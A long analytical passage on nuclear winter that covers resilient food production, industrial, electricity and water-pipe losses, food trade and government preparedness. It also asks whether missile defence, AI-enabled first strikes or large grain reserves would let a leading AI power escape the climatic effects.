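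They used optimisation to find the cheapest combinations of foods that would provide enough energy with as little malnutrition as possible. None of the diets was balanced. At first people would lack vitamins A, C, D and E, two B vitamins, calcium, zinc, iodine and selenium. Later the shortages would include vitamins K and B12. Seaweed and bacterial protein contain many of these nutrients, but people couldn't eat enough of either unless it was extensively processed.

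A person with a dollar a day could afford sugar made from wood but not much protein made from methane, and nobody can safely live mainly on sugar.

Asal's group concluded that preventing widespread starvation in poor countries would take substantial food aid as well as continued trade. Otherwise these countries would depend on the goodwill of richer ones that were short of food themselves. The group suggested that poor countries prepare to make resilient foods at home, add missing nutrients to staple foods, and sign agreements in advance for food and supplements. So the poorest billion people might not get enough calories even if the world could produce enough for everyone, as the 109% result shows.

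### What if the war destroys the factories?

Rivers and colleagues assumed that industry keeps working and that countries keep trading everything except food. In *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (2024), Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger estimated how much industry would be left. They located industrial sites with OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and calculated which ones the explosions and fires would destroy. They used seven historical disruptions to estimate how far the damage would spread to factories that lost their suppliers.

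In the main case, Russia hits the United States with 2,030 warheads of 100 to 800 kilotons and suffers proportionally similar damage itself. Industrial output falls by about 58% in each country and by at least 20% worldwide. These estimates exclude financial crises and attacks on other NATO countries, which would increase the losses. If India and Pakistan each fire 85 warheads of 15 kilotons at the other's cities, industrial output falls by about 5% in India and 22% in Pakistan.

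Even if a 20% loss cut the output of every resilient food by a fifth, the optimistic result would still leave the world with about 101% of the calories it needed. But this ignores the effect on ordinary farming, which also needs fertilizer, fuel and spare parts. The damage would also be uneven, because factory-made foods matter most in cold countries where the ground freezes, such as the United States and Russia.

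Trade in machinery could matter as much as trade in food. *Expansion of cropland area during an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario* estimates that farmers could meet 34% of the world's calorie needs from newly cleared land by the end of the first year if countries shared their land-clearing equipment. The figure would be 13% if only exporters pooled their equipment, and 9% if each country had only its own.

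*Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry* (Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues, 2025) models the extreme case, in which industry collapses everywhere. After a 150 Tg war, farmers grow winter wheat with oxen and other working animals, and without fertilizer. They could farm over 700 million hectares of existing cropland and clear another 120 million, mostly in the tropics. Over seven years they would harvest 8.3 billion tonnes of wheat and feed a quarter of it to the animals.

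This works out at roughly 1.4 tonnes per hectare a year. Wheat in the tropical growth chamber yielded more than that, so the estimate is not obviously too high for warm countries. Production would eventually equal 80% of human calorie needs, but only 30% of needs would be met because animals would eat some of the food and trade would collapse. Many of the people this farming could feed would also have to survive the years before it reached full output.

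### Electricity and water

A nuclear weapon exploded high above a country produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage power grids over a huge area. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models how a long power cut would affect food supplies through fuel, transport, the internet and the workforce. The model reproduced Venezuela's 2019 blackouts well.

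They then simulated two attacks on the United States. After a severe cyberattack, with power back within weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably be enough food for everyone if they shared it fairly. If an electromagnetic pulse hit most of the mainland and recovery took a year, there could be famine even without any cooling. In a nuclear winter, the country would also have to convert its paper mills and build its protein factories during that year.

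Cold could also cut off the water that people and food factories need. Cities bury their pipes below the depth that frost normally reaches, but in a severe nuclear winter frost would go deeper. *Frost depth increase under a nuclear winter scenario* (Lamilla Cuellar, Palm and colleagues, 2025) uses satellite images of lights and paved ground to estimate where the pipes are, and compares this with simulated frost after a war between the United States and Russia. It estimates that between 5 and 9 million kilometres of pipe in 92 countries could freeze. More than 2 billion people depend on these pipes as their main source of water.

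A simple defence is to pile soil on top of the pipes. Williams, Feng and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Protection of subterranean water infrastructure in an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario* that, in several scenarios, this would take 113 to 141 days and reduce the number of people affected to 161 million. Electric heating cables could protect pipes under important roads, but factories could make enough cable for less than 1% of the pipes at risk.

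Four or five months might be soon enough in some places after a war in spring, but if the war came in November, the ground in much of the north would already be freezing. Crews would also need diesel and earth-moving machines that farmers would want for clearing land. The studies of food, water and industry each cover one problem, so nobody knows how well a country could deal with all of them in the same year.

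### Would countries keep selling food?

Rivers and colleagues think most food trade would probably stop unless governments had agreed beforehand to keep it going. Countries restricted exports during the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, in early 2020 because of COVID-19, and in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. These shocks were all tiny compared with a nuclear winter. Bans by a few large exporters might set off others, since each ban makes food scarcer for the countries that still trade.

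Some trade might survive anyway. Australia and Argentina could have food to spare. Countries with long coastlines would soon grow more seaweed than their people could eat, and would want to sell it inland. A country with full stores could also send food early in return for a promise of food later, though the recipient might break that promise.

Resilient foods could make trade more likely, because a government that expects its own factories to deliver has less reason to hoard. But it would have to decide on exports in the first few months, before most of the factories had produced anything, so it would need to believe in advance that they would deliver.

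The researchers mainly reply to such doubts by saying that the obstacles are political and logistical. Jehn argues in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* that nothing in physics or current technology would stop humanity from producing enough food, and that the hard parts are distribution, trade and coordination. The estimates of gas, wood and farmland support his claim that enough food could be produced.

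Producing the food quickly enough may be harder. The seaweed farms in Rivers's model need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, some 300 times the 2016 rate of production. The world makes enough plastic for this but doesn't have enough machines to twist it into rope. Political obstacles can also be large, and Jehn writes that researchers have hardly begun to study how trade could survive a nuclear war.

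### Have governments prepared?

As far as public documents show, governments have done very little to prepare. Rivers and colleagues call for response plans like those governments already have for tsunamis and nuclear power plant accidents. They estimate that the research and pilot plants that their resilient food figures depend on would cost $30 million to $300 million. No government appears to have run such a pilot at scale to prepare for a nuclear winter.

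New Zealand has thought about the problem more than most countries, but its official planning still leaves it out. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, reviewed a draft government briefing on long-term hazards from August 2025. They praised its emphasis on preparing early, but found that it concentrated on familiar natural hazards and omitted nuclear war and nuclear winter. The United Nations' latest list of hazards also omits nuclear war and failures of the food system, though it includes asteroid impacts and large volcanic eruptions.

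The missing preparations include laws that reserve grain for people. Farmers and fuel companies might otherwise find it profitable to keep using grain for feed and biofuel for 6 to 12 months after the war. In the model, giving people priority from the start feeds another 14% of the population when there is no trade, so a country that had to draft and debate the rules after the war could lose many lives.

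The Second World War is a good precedent for changing food production and distribution quickly. Farmers in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands switched from livestock and cash crops to staple foods, and favoured milk over meat. Britain quickly introduced rationing and price controls, and the diet of its poorest people improved. But Britain kept importing food throughout the war, and its crops had normal warmth and sunlight, unlike crops in a nuclear winter.

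### Islands and food exporters

A few countries might manage without much outside help. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 studies and other documents to assess which places could best withstand global catastrophes, including nuclear war, pandemics and the loss of infrastructure. It concluded that Australia is plausibly the most resilient country. Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand come next, according to Live Science's *Where on Earth is safest from global catastrophe?*, while the United States is not especially well placed.

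Large islands in the Southern Hemisphere have advantages in a nuclear winter. The surrounding ocean keeps them warmer, no country there has nuclear weapons, and their water pipes are less likely to freeze. Australia also produces a lot of food and energy. But its alliance with the United States could make it a target, and its good result in the famine study depends on wheat that might fall over in dim light.

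New Zealand's main weakness is its dependence on imports. Boyd and Wilson report that a long breakdown in trade would threaten its supply of industrial goods, including fuel for farm machinery, while the cold reduced its harvests. Even if the country could grow plenty of food, it might struggle to harvest it or move it to the cities. Boyd and Wilson suggest keeping minimum fuel reserves for farming and transport, and making biofuel from local canola, tallow or wood. New Zealand also has a small industrial base, so it could not easily make spare parts or build food factories.

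The review's ranking is only a rough guide, because it rests partly on how often other authors mention a country, and researchers in Australia and New Zealand have written a good deal about their own countries. The review also says that no place is a complete refuge, and that some strengths are weaknesses in a different disaster. For example, a large industrial base helps a country make resilient foods but makes it more dependent on digital systems that could fail.

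Jehn's group suggests that Australia and New Zealand could hold food stockpiles and seed banks for other countries and help coordinate an international response. That would require agreements before a war. Jehn told Live Science that the chance of finding a good compromise afterwards "seems slim".

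## Would missile defence or a successful first strike keep the winter away?

If a first strike burned few cities and a missile shield stopped nearly everything fired in reply, the war would probably not cause a nuclear winter. No country can do this today. Even a country that gained this ability would have to worry about smoke from cities outside its shield.

### Self-assured destruction

In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) argued that a large first strike would be suicide for the attacker even if the other side never fired back. The United States then had about 1,050 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, and each also had dozens of bomber bases, submarine ports and command centres. An attacker would need two or three warheads for each target, or 2,200 to 4,500 in all. Sagan put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe at very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads,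 so the first strike alone could cross it. The wind might bring the cold and dark to the attacker after about ten days.

Robock and Toon (2012) made the same argument about modern arsenals in *Self-assured destruction*. They wrote that even after the cuts planned under New START, a war between the United States and Russia could produce a nuclear winter, so an attack by either side could be suicidal.

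Part of Sagan's argument doesn't apply to modern weapons. In one of the TTAPS group's scenarios, 3,000 megatons exploded on military targets without starting any fires. The cooling came from dust. The warheads, of 1 to 10 megatons each, threw about 25,000 tonnes of fine dust into the upper atmosphere per megaton, or 75 Tg in total. At the same rate, a thousand 100-kiloton warheads would raise only 2.5 Tg, and Sagan thought severe effects required about 100 Tg. So with present arsenals, self-assured destruction depends almost entirely on soot, and the attacker's own strikes have to burn enough cities to produce it.

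In the National Academies committee's scenario for a war between the United States and Russia, 400 of the 2,000 warheads explode in or next to cities. If the attacker fires half of these, its own weapons would start 200 city fires. Each would put 0.02 to 0.14 Tg of soot in the stratosphere, depending mainly on how much there is to burn, for a total of 4 to 28 Tg. At the low end, the United States could feed itself easily. At the high end, climate model results range from a mild cooling to a disaster. An attacker using today's weapons might therefore well ruin itself, but nobody can show that it would.

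### Teller's reply

Edward Teller, the physicist often called the father of the hydrogen bomb, was Sagan's best-known opponent. He called the predictions "premature", according to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that Teller argued there were too many unknowns to say how the climate would change, but did not directly deny that a nuclear war could cool the planet.

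Teller was right that the early predictions were shaky. Sagan wanted to cut the world's arsenals by more than 90%, which might weaken deterrence, and a government could reasonably ask for better evidence before trying it. But the same uncertainty is also a reason not to strike first, because a government planning a first strike needs to be confident that the strike won't destroy its own harvests.

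Few people in power changed their minds either way. Reagan used nuclear winter to justify his missile defence programme, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory report. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the theory only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which was already its policy. At a hearing, Sagan complained that the Pentagon had used its review to justify its plans instead of rethinking them, and said he would have given the review a D as a student paper. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, replied that he "didn't hear a word of science" from Sagan (Los Angeles Times, *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*).

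### Could AI make a first strike feasible?

Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because it would cost too much, and that AI could change this. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead could then afford three things:

- enough radar and laser satellites, with underwater drones, to find and follow submarines and missile trucks
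- missiles accurate enough to destroy a silo with a very small warhead
- tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, to stop whatever the strike missed

He relies mainly on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to counter a weapon compared with what the other side paid for it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. The reverse is true if AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile.

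A tenfold cut in costs would be hard to achieve. At two American rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and development takes 28 to 48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22%. If AI made all of that free, the companies would still spend 31 to 51% of what they spend now, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the cut would have to come from production. Pimpale argues that research, administration and sales also make parts expensive. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to measure its own orientation, can cost over $100,000, while its components may cost only a few thousand. That makes large savings plausible, but some of them would come from making the parts in bulk, which a rival could also do.

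In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that about 100,000 space-based interceptors would cost around $20 billion, or $200,000 each. This is less than a hundredth of the $3.5 trillion that Winter-Levy mentioned for a shield against North Korea. The two figures cover different systems, but the gap shows how much Pimpale's argument depends on cheap mass production, which he calls the central technical uncertainty. The United States now has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target, so it could expect to stop about 24 warheads.

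He thinks a shield against an intact arsenal is implausible, even with AI. He thinks it could work very well against the few dozen warheads left after a successful first strike, given three to five years to build it. The shield therefore depends on the strike succeeding. Nobody could hide a shield of this size, so the rival would have those three to five years to respond.

### What would these weapons do to the soot?

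Pimpale's article discusses deaths from fallout but not soot. His weapons would have a large effect on it all the same.

Better sensors would let an attacker destroy some submarines in mid-ocean and some missile trucks on remote roads, where the explosions would not start city fires. But Pimpale thinks the easiest time to strike is in peacetime, without warning, when most submarines are in port, the trucks are in their garrisons and the bombers are on their airfields. Some of these places are close to cities, where buildings would burn. He cites a 1986 study of a Soviet attack on the United States with half-megaton weapons, in which blast and fire at the missile silos would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people, while the attack on bomber bases would kill 4.2 to 6.7 million.

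Smaller warheads would help much more. Pimpale estimates that with better guidance, a warhead of 5 kilotons or less could destroy a hardened silo, and that a strike with the smallest warheads might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. A 5-kiloton explosion would burn at most about a third of the area that burned at Hiroshima. Many silos are surrounded by farmland, where the smoke would contain little soot and stay low. Dust would hardly matter either, because a thousand such warheads would raise about 0.1 Tg at the rate the TTAPS group used for much larger weapons, and their fireballs would be too small to carry it into the stratosphere.

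Sagan wrote that even several thousand small, accurate warheads that burrowed into the ground before exploding might not trigger a nuclear winter, and called them "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon". He still opposed them, because a rival would take them as a sign that someone was preparing a climatically safe attack, and the rival's submarines could retaliate anyway. There would also be a long and dangerous period in which a country had enough of the new weapons to frighten its rival and enough of the old ones to cause a winter. An AI leader would have the same problem if it got its sensors and interceptors before it replaced its larger warheads.

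A warhead destroyed in space burns nothing on the ground. Sagan pointed out that an interception at low altitude could still start a fire below if the incoming warhead explodes when it is hit, or if the interceptor is itself nuclear. The orbital interceptors Pimpale has in mind would avoid this.

### A soot budget for a one-sided war

The soot from a war between an AI leader and a weaker nuclear rival has three sources:

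total soot = soot from the leader's strikes + soot from the rival's warheads that get through + soot from fires in other countries

The table assumes that the rival fires 1,000 warheads at cities and the leader intercepts some of them. Each city hit produces the same 0.02 to 0.14 Tg of soot as before. The last column assumes that 6% of the soot reaches the stratosphere, as in the Los Alamos simulations, instead of the usual assumption that four-fifths stays up.

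| Share stopped | Warheads that hit | Soot in the stratosphere | With the Los Alamos share |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 20 to 140 Tg | 1.5 to 11 Tg |
| 50% | 500 | 10 to 70 Tg | 0.8 to 5 Tg |
| 90% | 100 | 2 to 14 Tg | 0.2 to 1 Tg |
| 95% | 50 | 1 to 7 Tg | 0.1 to 0.5 Tg |
| 99% | 10 | 0.2 to 1.4 Tg | 0.02 to 0.1 Tg |

The third column assumes that every hit starts a mass fire and that no two fires burn the same ground. Both assumptions raise its numbers. Overlap would be common with 1,000 hits on one country and rare with 50, so missile defence would cut the soot by somewhat less than the table implies.

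Los Alamos also assumed much less fuel. If its suburban fires had turned 2% of the burned fuel into soot, 1,000 Hiroshima-sized weapons would have put only about 0.04 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. The figures in the last column are probably too low for fierce fires in humid weather, because the simulated air was dry. They could be about right for concrete cities that smoulder.

Arms control has done more than interceptors to make it conceivable that a missile defence could prevent a nuclear winter. Sagan's optimistic estimate was that 5 to 30% of missiles would get through. In 1983 the two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, and 5% of that is 900, well within the range he thought risked a nuclear winter. Five percent of the warheads New START allowed Russia is 78.

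It would take far fewer hits to devastate an AI leader than to threaten its harvests with soot from its own burning cities. Fifty hits could destroy most of its large cities, but the resulting 1 to 7 Tg of soot would still leave the United States with surplus food, ignoring other damage from the war. Reaching 16 Tg, where the American surplus in the famine study disappears, would take about 110 to 800 hits, and a president willing to lose 110 cities would not be deterred by a bad harvest.

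If all the fires are in the leader's own cities, nuclear winter adds little to ordinary deterrence, because a missile shield good enough to save the cities would also save the crops. Nuclear winter becomes a separate constraint only when the fires are elsewhere.

### Fires that a shield at home would not stop

A first strike with today's larger warheads, some aimed at ports, airfields and headquarters in or near the rival's cities, could produce the 4 to 28 Tg of soot estimated above even if the leader suffered no damage at home. Using small warheads would greatly reduce this amount, but only if the war ended with the first strike. If the rival fought on and the leader began to hit the rival's cities, soot from the leader's own attacks could quickly become the largest part of the total.

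The leader's harvest would also depend on whether its allies were protected. Suppose the rival fires 800 warheads at the leader and 200 at allies that have no shield. If the leader stops 95% of the warheads aimed at it, 40 get through, and all 200 hit the allies. Those 240 fires would produce about 5 to 34 Tg of soot, the same as if the shield had stopped only 76% of all 1,000 warheads. The leader could lose much of its harvest to fires in cities thousands of kilometres away. Interceptors that hit missiles soon after launch would protect allies too, whichever way the missiles were heading, but interceptors based on the ground at home would not.

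A leader might also have to fight more than one nuclear state. Pimpale notes that Britain and France are bound by treaty to help the United States if China attacks it, though he thinks it very unclear whether they would. The two countries have about 500 warheads in total. Military targets in Europe tend to be close to cities, so Sagan thought that attacks on the European nuclear powers might cause a climatic catastrophe with fewer warheads than attacks on the United States or the Soviet Union.

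A war between the great powers could also set off a war between other countries, such as India and Pakistan, and an AI leader could do very little about it. Estimates of the soot this second war would add range from under 1 Tg (National Academies) to 37 Tg (one of Toon's estimates).

Finally, the rival can build more missiles. If it fired 2,000 warheads instead of 1,000, a defence that stops 95% would let through 100, and the leader would have to stop 97.5% to get back to 50. Sagan and Pimpale both expect a threatened country to do this. Pimpale thinks a leader with cheap enough interceptors could keep up. That's possible, but those interceptors don't exist yet, and the rival can start at once with designs it already has.

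All of this assumes a war. Pimpale also considers a leading country that builds its weapons openly and lets its rival see that resistance is hopeless. If the rival gave in, there would be no fires to cause a nuclear winter. But the rival would have to believe that the leader was prepared to strike, and the threat would be less credible if the rival thought a strike might starve the leader's own people.

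### Would the rival carry out a threat that starved its own people?

In self-assured destruction, as Sagan used the term, the fires an attacker starts harm the attacker too, whatever the victim threatens or does. But a leading country with small, accurate warheads might avoid starting those fires, and the danger would then depend on whether the rival chose to retaliate.

Threatening to cause a nuclear winter could be a bad choice for the rival. In the famine study, 16 Tg of soot cut food supplies by around half in Russia and China but hardly at all in the United States, so either country would mainly be threatening to starve its own people. The United States would be in serious trouble only with more soot, which would leave Russia and China even worse off. The threat would be more believable if China were the leader and the United States the rival, since China would go hungry first.

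A low-casualty first strike makes it harder for the rival to decide to retaliate. If the strike killed tens of thousands of soldiers but left the cities standing, the rival's government would still have nearly all of its people to lose. In the usual picture of a nuclear war, the attacked government has little reason to hold back because it has already lost most of what it wanted to protect.

Sagan imagined a country that attacked with too few warheads to cause a winter, hoping that its victim would not retaliate for fear of causing one. He thought this hope was foolish because nobody could predict the response. A government might decide in advance to retaliate, since a reputation for not doing so would invite attack. It could destroy a few important cities immediately, or wait some months for the smoke to clear and then retaliate on a large scale.

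A government can also arrange for retaliation to happen without a fresh decision, as with the British letters and the Soviet Dead Hand system. Neither depends on whether anyone will have enough to eat afterwards. A threat to retaliate against the leading country's cities is believable for the usual reasons. An additional threat to cool the planet is much less believable and probably adds little.

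The leader also has to know about the danger and believe in it. Sagan himself pointed out that a doomsday machine is useless if the other side has never heard of it. Governments' belief in nuclear winter has been uneven. The Soviet government said in public that it was proven, but Scouras and colleagues recount that an American specialist told Congress in 1984 there was no public sign of any effect on Soviet strategy or civil defence. Forty years later, according to Robock and colleagues, the Pentagon agency that models nuclear attacks includes blast and some fallout but not climate. A president who relied on those models would not see an estimate of the winter. China may take nuclear winter more seriously. Ross notes that it was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the UN's new study, while the United States abstained.

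A leader who accepts the nuclear winter theory may hold back from striking a rival who thinks it is nonsense, and the rival then benefits from that caution without being cautious itself. Scouras and colleagues think the theory might strengthen deterrence a little by making war look even worse, or weaken it by making the United States look afraid to use its weapons. They suspect that neither effect is large, because the immediate consequences of nuclear war are already so terrible.

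### How should a planner decide when no test is possible?

Expert estimates of the climatic damage from the same nuclear war range from negligible to ruinous, and no experiment can test them. Sagan advised assuming that the threshold for nuclear winter lies below the bottom of the plausible range. That is sensible for a country deciding whether to start a war, but it is too simple as a general rule, because almost any policy, including disarmament, could conceivably lead to disaster.

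A rough calculation does better. Let *p* be the chance that a strike leads to a ruinous winter, *L* the loss if it does, and *G* the gain if it doesn't. On these terms alone, the strike is worth considering only if

*p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If ruin would be 20 times as bad as victory would be good, *p* has to be below 1 in 21, or just under 5%. If it would be 100 times as bad, *p* has to be below 1%. Nobody can measure these values properly, but even a planner who mostly trusts a favourable study can face too high a risk. Suppose a planner is 80% sure that the Los Alamos study is right and winter is impossible, and thinks that if the study is wrong the chance of ruin is one in two. Then *p* is 10%, which is above both limits.

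Present evidence does not seem to support a *p* below 5% for an attack that burned hundreds of city districts. The direct risk from small warheads used against silos and submarines at sea could well be lower. But *p* has to cover the whole war, including a failed strike, retaliation against undefended allies and other countries joining in. These are probably the larger part of the risk, and even a planner who was sure about the smoke would still be guessing about them.

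The calculation also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which may not be true in a crisis. A government that believed its rival was about to attack would compare the nuclear winter it might cause with one it might suffer anyway, and could decide to strike first. Pimpale expects countries that fear for their deterrents to allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning, even before anyone has built the new weapons. That would leave governments less time to consider climate models.

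Scouras and colleagues consider what a government could do in the meantime. It could carry on as now, fund more research, hedge, or try to make a nuclear winter impossible. They reject carrying on as now because it ignores what might be the worst consequence of a nuclear war. They also reject trying to make a nuclear winter impossible, because they don't expect countries to give up enough weapons. Hedging includes choosing different targets and using smaller warheads, but they worry that a country that could fight a nuclear war without wrecking the climate would have one less reason to avoid it. They recommend starting with research, though they admit that governments can use it as an excuse to put off a decision forever.

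Fire research could settle some of this. If researchers found little to burn around a given port or airfield, the risk from a limited strike would be lower, but planners could not use that finding to predict whether the war would stay limited.

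## Could an AI leader feed its own people through the winter?

The United States could buy enough food to feed its whole population for five years for roughly $70 to $90 billion at today's grain prices. China would find this much harder, and the world as a whole could not do it. AI could help a country produce new food after a war, but most of the delay comes from building factories and growing crops, so even an AI leader would need to have a lot of food stored.

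### How much grain would it take?

Suppose each person needs 2,100 kilocalories a day and a kilogram of grain provides 3,400. Five years' food is then:

2,100 × 365 × 5 ÷ 3,400 ≈ 1,130 kg of grain per person

| | United States | China | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 340 million | 1.4 billion | 8 billion |
| Grain for five years | 380 million tonnes | 1.6 billion tonnes | 9 billion tonnes |
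| Cost at the US farm price of maize | $71 billion | $290 billion | $1.7 trillion |

The American reserve would be slightly smaller than this year's US maize crop, which is 15.893 billion bushels, or about 404 million tonnes, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Lowers Corn Yield to 179.6 BPA* (2026). The price comes from the US Department of Agriculture's monthly *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2026), which forecasts farm prices of $4.70 a bushel for maize ($185 a tonne) and $6.30 for wheat ($231 a tonne). An all-wheat reserve would cost about $89 billion.

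The country could fill the reserve in ten years by setting aside 1.5 billion bushels of maize a year, less than a third of what its ethanol plants used in 2022.

The cost of storage is harder to estimate. The bins would have to hold almost a whole maize harvest, and the government would have to keep selling old grain and buying fresh. If storage cost $20 a tonne a year, keeping the full reserve would cost almost $8 billion a year. Buying the grain and storing it for 20 years would cost about $230 billion. This is a fifteenth of Winter-Levy's figure for a shield against North Korea, but more than ten times Pimpale's figure for AI-built interceptors.

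China's reserve would equal more than half of the world's annual cereal harvest. USDA (2025) put the Chinese wheat crop at 140 million tonnes, so the reserve would be 11 times as large as that crop, though China also grows a lot of rice and maize. USDA expects the world to have about 755 million tonnes of wheat, maize and rice left at the end of this season. If China owned all of this grain, it could feed its people for only 2.4 years.

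The world as a whole harvests too little grain to build such a stockpile quickly. The UN's food agency, FAO (2026), expects countries to grow 2,999 million tonnes of cereals this year and use 2,971 million. It forecasts that stocks will grow by 17 million tonnes, to about a third of a year's use. At that rate, the world would take more than 450 years to save 9 billion tonnes. It could go faster by eating less meat, since animals eat roughly 1.1 billion tonnes of cereals a year, judging by FAO's figures. But even if all of that grain went into storage instead, building the stockpile would take about eight years.

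A rich country can insure itself because it has its own surplus or can outbid others for theirs. The rest of the world would pay part of the cost through higher prices. Saving 38 million tonnes a year would take the equivalent of 7.5% of the world's cereal trade, and buying the whole reserve in one year would take three-quarters of that trade. FAO (2026) warned in December that cereal markets are still very vulnerable to shocks, and that expensive fertilizer and fuel are already discouraging farmers from planting wheat.

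Grain alone is also a poor diet. Maize protein contains too little lysine, an amino acid people need. Factories already make 2.2 million tonnes of lysine a year, according to García Martínez and colleagues. The reserve would also need vitamins and some fat. American soybeans could provide much of the fat. The soybean oil used in American biodiesel in 2022 contained enough calories for more than 50 million people.

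### How much does the United States already have?

The answer depends heavily on the month. USDA's October figures imply that the country will have about 18.1 billion bushels of maize to use between September 2026 and August 2027, including what was left from the year before. If people, animals and factories use it at an even rate, the amount in store falls like this:

| Date | Maize in store | How long it could feed all Americans |
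|---|---|---|
| 1 December | 356 million tonnes | 4.6 years |
| 1 May | 184 million tonnes | 2.4 years |
| 31 August | 46 million tonnes | 7 months |

If war broke out in early December, the United States would already have nearly the whole five-year reserve in storage. It would have very little in late August, although wheat would add a few months of food and the new maize crop would be almost ripe. With 16 Tg of soot or less, the timing would hardly matter, because the country could live on its harvests.

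These numbers help explain García Martínez and colleagues' suggestion that, even after a 150 Tg war, the United States might meet its people's minimum needs mostly by feeding them the crops that now go to animals and fuel. In the 2022 famine study, by contrast, the country has almost no food by the second year, probably because the study assumes that food stores are empty by then.

The table shows a best case. Exporters would have to break their contracts, and farmers would have to stop feeding grain to most of their pigs and chickens within days. Mills would have to grind far more maize for people than they do now. A government that hesitated for six months would lose about two years' worth of food.

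Five years' grain might also be too little, because maize production would take 7 to 12 years to recover after a 150 Tg war. But some harvests would return before then, so the reserve would last longer than five years. If farms covered 40% of needs throughout, it would last more than eight.

### What could AI speed up?

| Task | What AI could do faster | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
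| Building food factories | design, planning, finding faults | making tanks and centrifuges, pouring concrete |
| Improving microbes | choosing strains and growing conditions | feeding trials on people |
| Changing crops | deciding what to plant where | multiplying seed, waiting for harvests |
| Supplying energy | design, running the grid | building power stations and lines |
| Rationing and transport | tracking stocks, routing trucks | fuel, vehicles, public consent |

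The plants that make protein from natural gas show how much these delays matter. The methane study allows 4 weeks for planning, 27 for building and about 22 for fixing problems. The time to full output is:

weeks to full output = (4 + 22) ÷ speed-up from AI + 27

Without AI, this comes to 53 weeks. If AI made planning and fault-finding ten times faster, it would be about 30 weeks, and if they took no time at all, it would still be 27. To go below that, a country would have to build faster, which means having more welders, cranes and tank factories, or robots that can do the same work. As of late 2026, AI does much more of the work of software engineers than of welders or pipefitters. General-purpose robots are still mostly at the trial stage in factories, and building a chemical plant is much less predictable than working on a production line.

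An American plan might supply about half of people's calories from bacterial protein and a quarter from wood sugar, which people can safely eat in those amounts. For 340 million people, this would take about 250 protein plants and 170 average paper mills converted to make sugar. Fast construction would cost around $130 billion. If the country had a quarter of the world's capacity for building such plants, it would need two rounds of construction, or a little over a year. Stored grain would have to provide all the food for about 18 months, while the factories started up, and then a quarter of the diet. The reserve needed to last five years would fall from 380 million to about 180 million tonnes.

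Building the protein plants before a war would cost only about $80 billion, because crews could work normal hours. Crews would also have time to fix the problems. The plants could sell animal feed in the meantime, although nobody has shown that so many could make a profit.

#### Better microbes

Even after heat treatment, nucleic acids limit people to about 200 grams of bacterial protein a day. If AI helped researchers find a microbe or a process that halved the nucleic acids again, the limit would double to 400 grams, which would supply a full day's calories.

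That much powder would contain about 270 grams of protein, more than four times what a person needs, and eating that much protein for years might be harmful. A microbe that stored more fat or starch would be more useful. AI could propose one, but people would still have to eat the food for months before anyone knew it was safe. A government could do this testing cheaply in peacetime.

#### Cheap energy

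Feeding one person on protein made from hydrogen takes about one kilowatt of constant power. Feeding all Americans this way would take 340 gigawatts, the output of about 340 large nuclear reactors. An AI leader would already have built many power stations for its data centres, and it could switch some of their electricity to making food. The electricity used by a one-gigawatt data centre could feed about a million people.

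The leader would have to give up some computing when it might want AI most. It would still need to build the tanks and the equipment that makes the hydrogen, so cheap power would do more to lower the price of this food than to make it available sooner.

#### Planning and rationing

AI would probably help soonest here, because the trucks, warehouses and cattle already exist. García Martínez and colleagues describe a typical problem in which farmers would need to move as many cattle as possible from feedlots to pasture, then slaughter the rest at a rate that slaughterhouses and cold stores could handle. Software could update the plan daily. A large country could also move crops to its warmer regions without negotiating with other countries.

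Cutting waste would stretch the supply further. In 2022 the world lost 13% of its food before it reached shops and wasted another 19% in shops, restaurants and homes. High prices would prevent much of this loss and waste even without AI. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that if food prices tripled, losses after harvest would fall from 24–29% to 6–10%.

AI could also help a government judge how strictly to ration food. Satellites could measure the soot within weeks, and better models might then predict the next few harvests. But even with a good forecast, people would not accept small rations while the warehouses were full.

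#### Depending on electricity

The foods that AI helps with most are also the ones that need power and working factories. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, argues that a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could wreck the country's power grid and electronics, including its data centres. It doubts that the country could intercept every warhead before it exploded at that height. García Martínez and colleagues add that AI progress could make infrastructure collapse more likely by helping attackers with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

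Stored grain stays edible through a power cut, so even an AI leader with excellent factories would be wise to keep a large reserve.

### Could an automated industry grow fast enough?

People who expect very capable AI sometimes imagine it doing every industrial job, from mining to assembling robots. Robots could then build more robots and the factories to make them. A country could spread this industry across its whole territory, rebuild whatever a war destroyed and grow its food indoors.

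Sceptics answer that a nuclear war would destroy the supply chains such an economy runs on. In their view, rebuilding a country's whole food system afterwards would take biotechnology so advanced it would look like magic to us. They also expect shortages of materials and land to slow growth that looks exponential at first.

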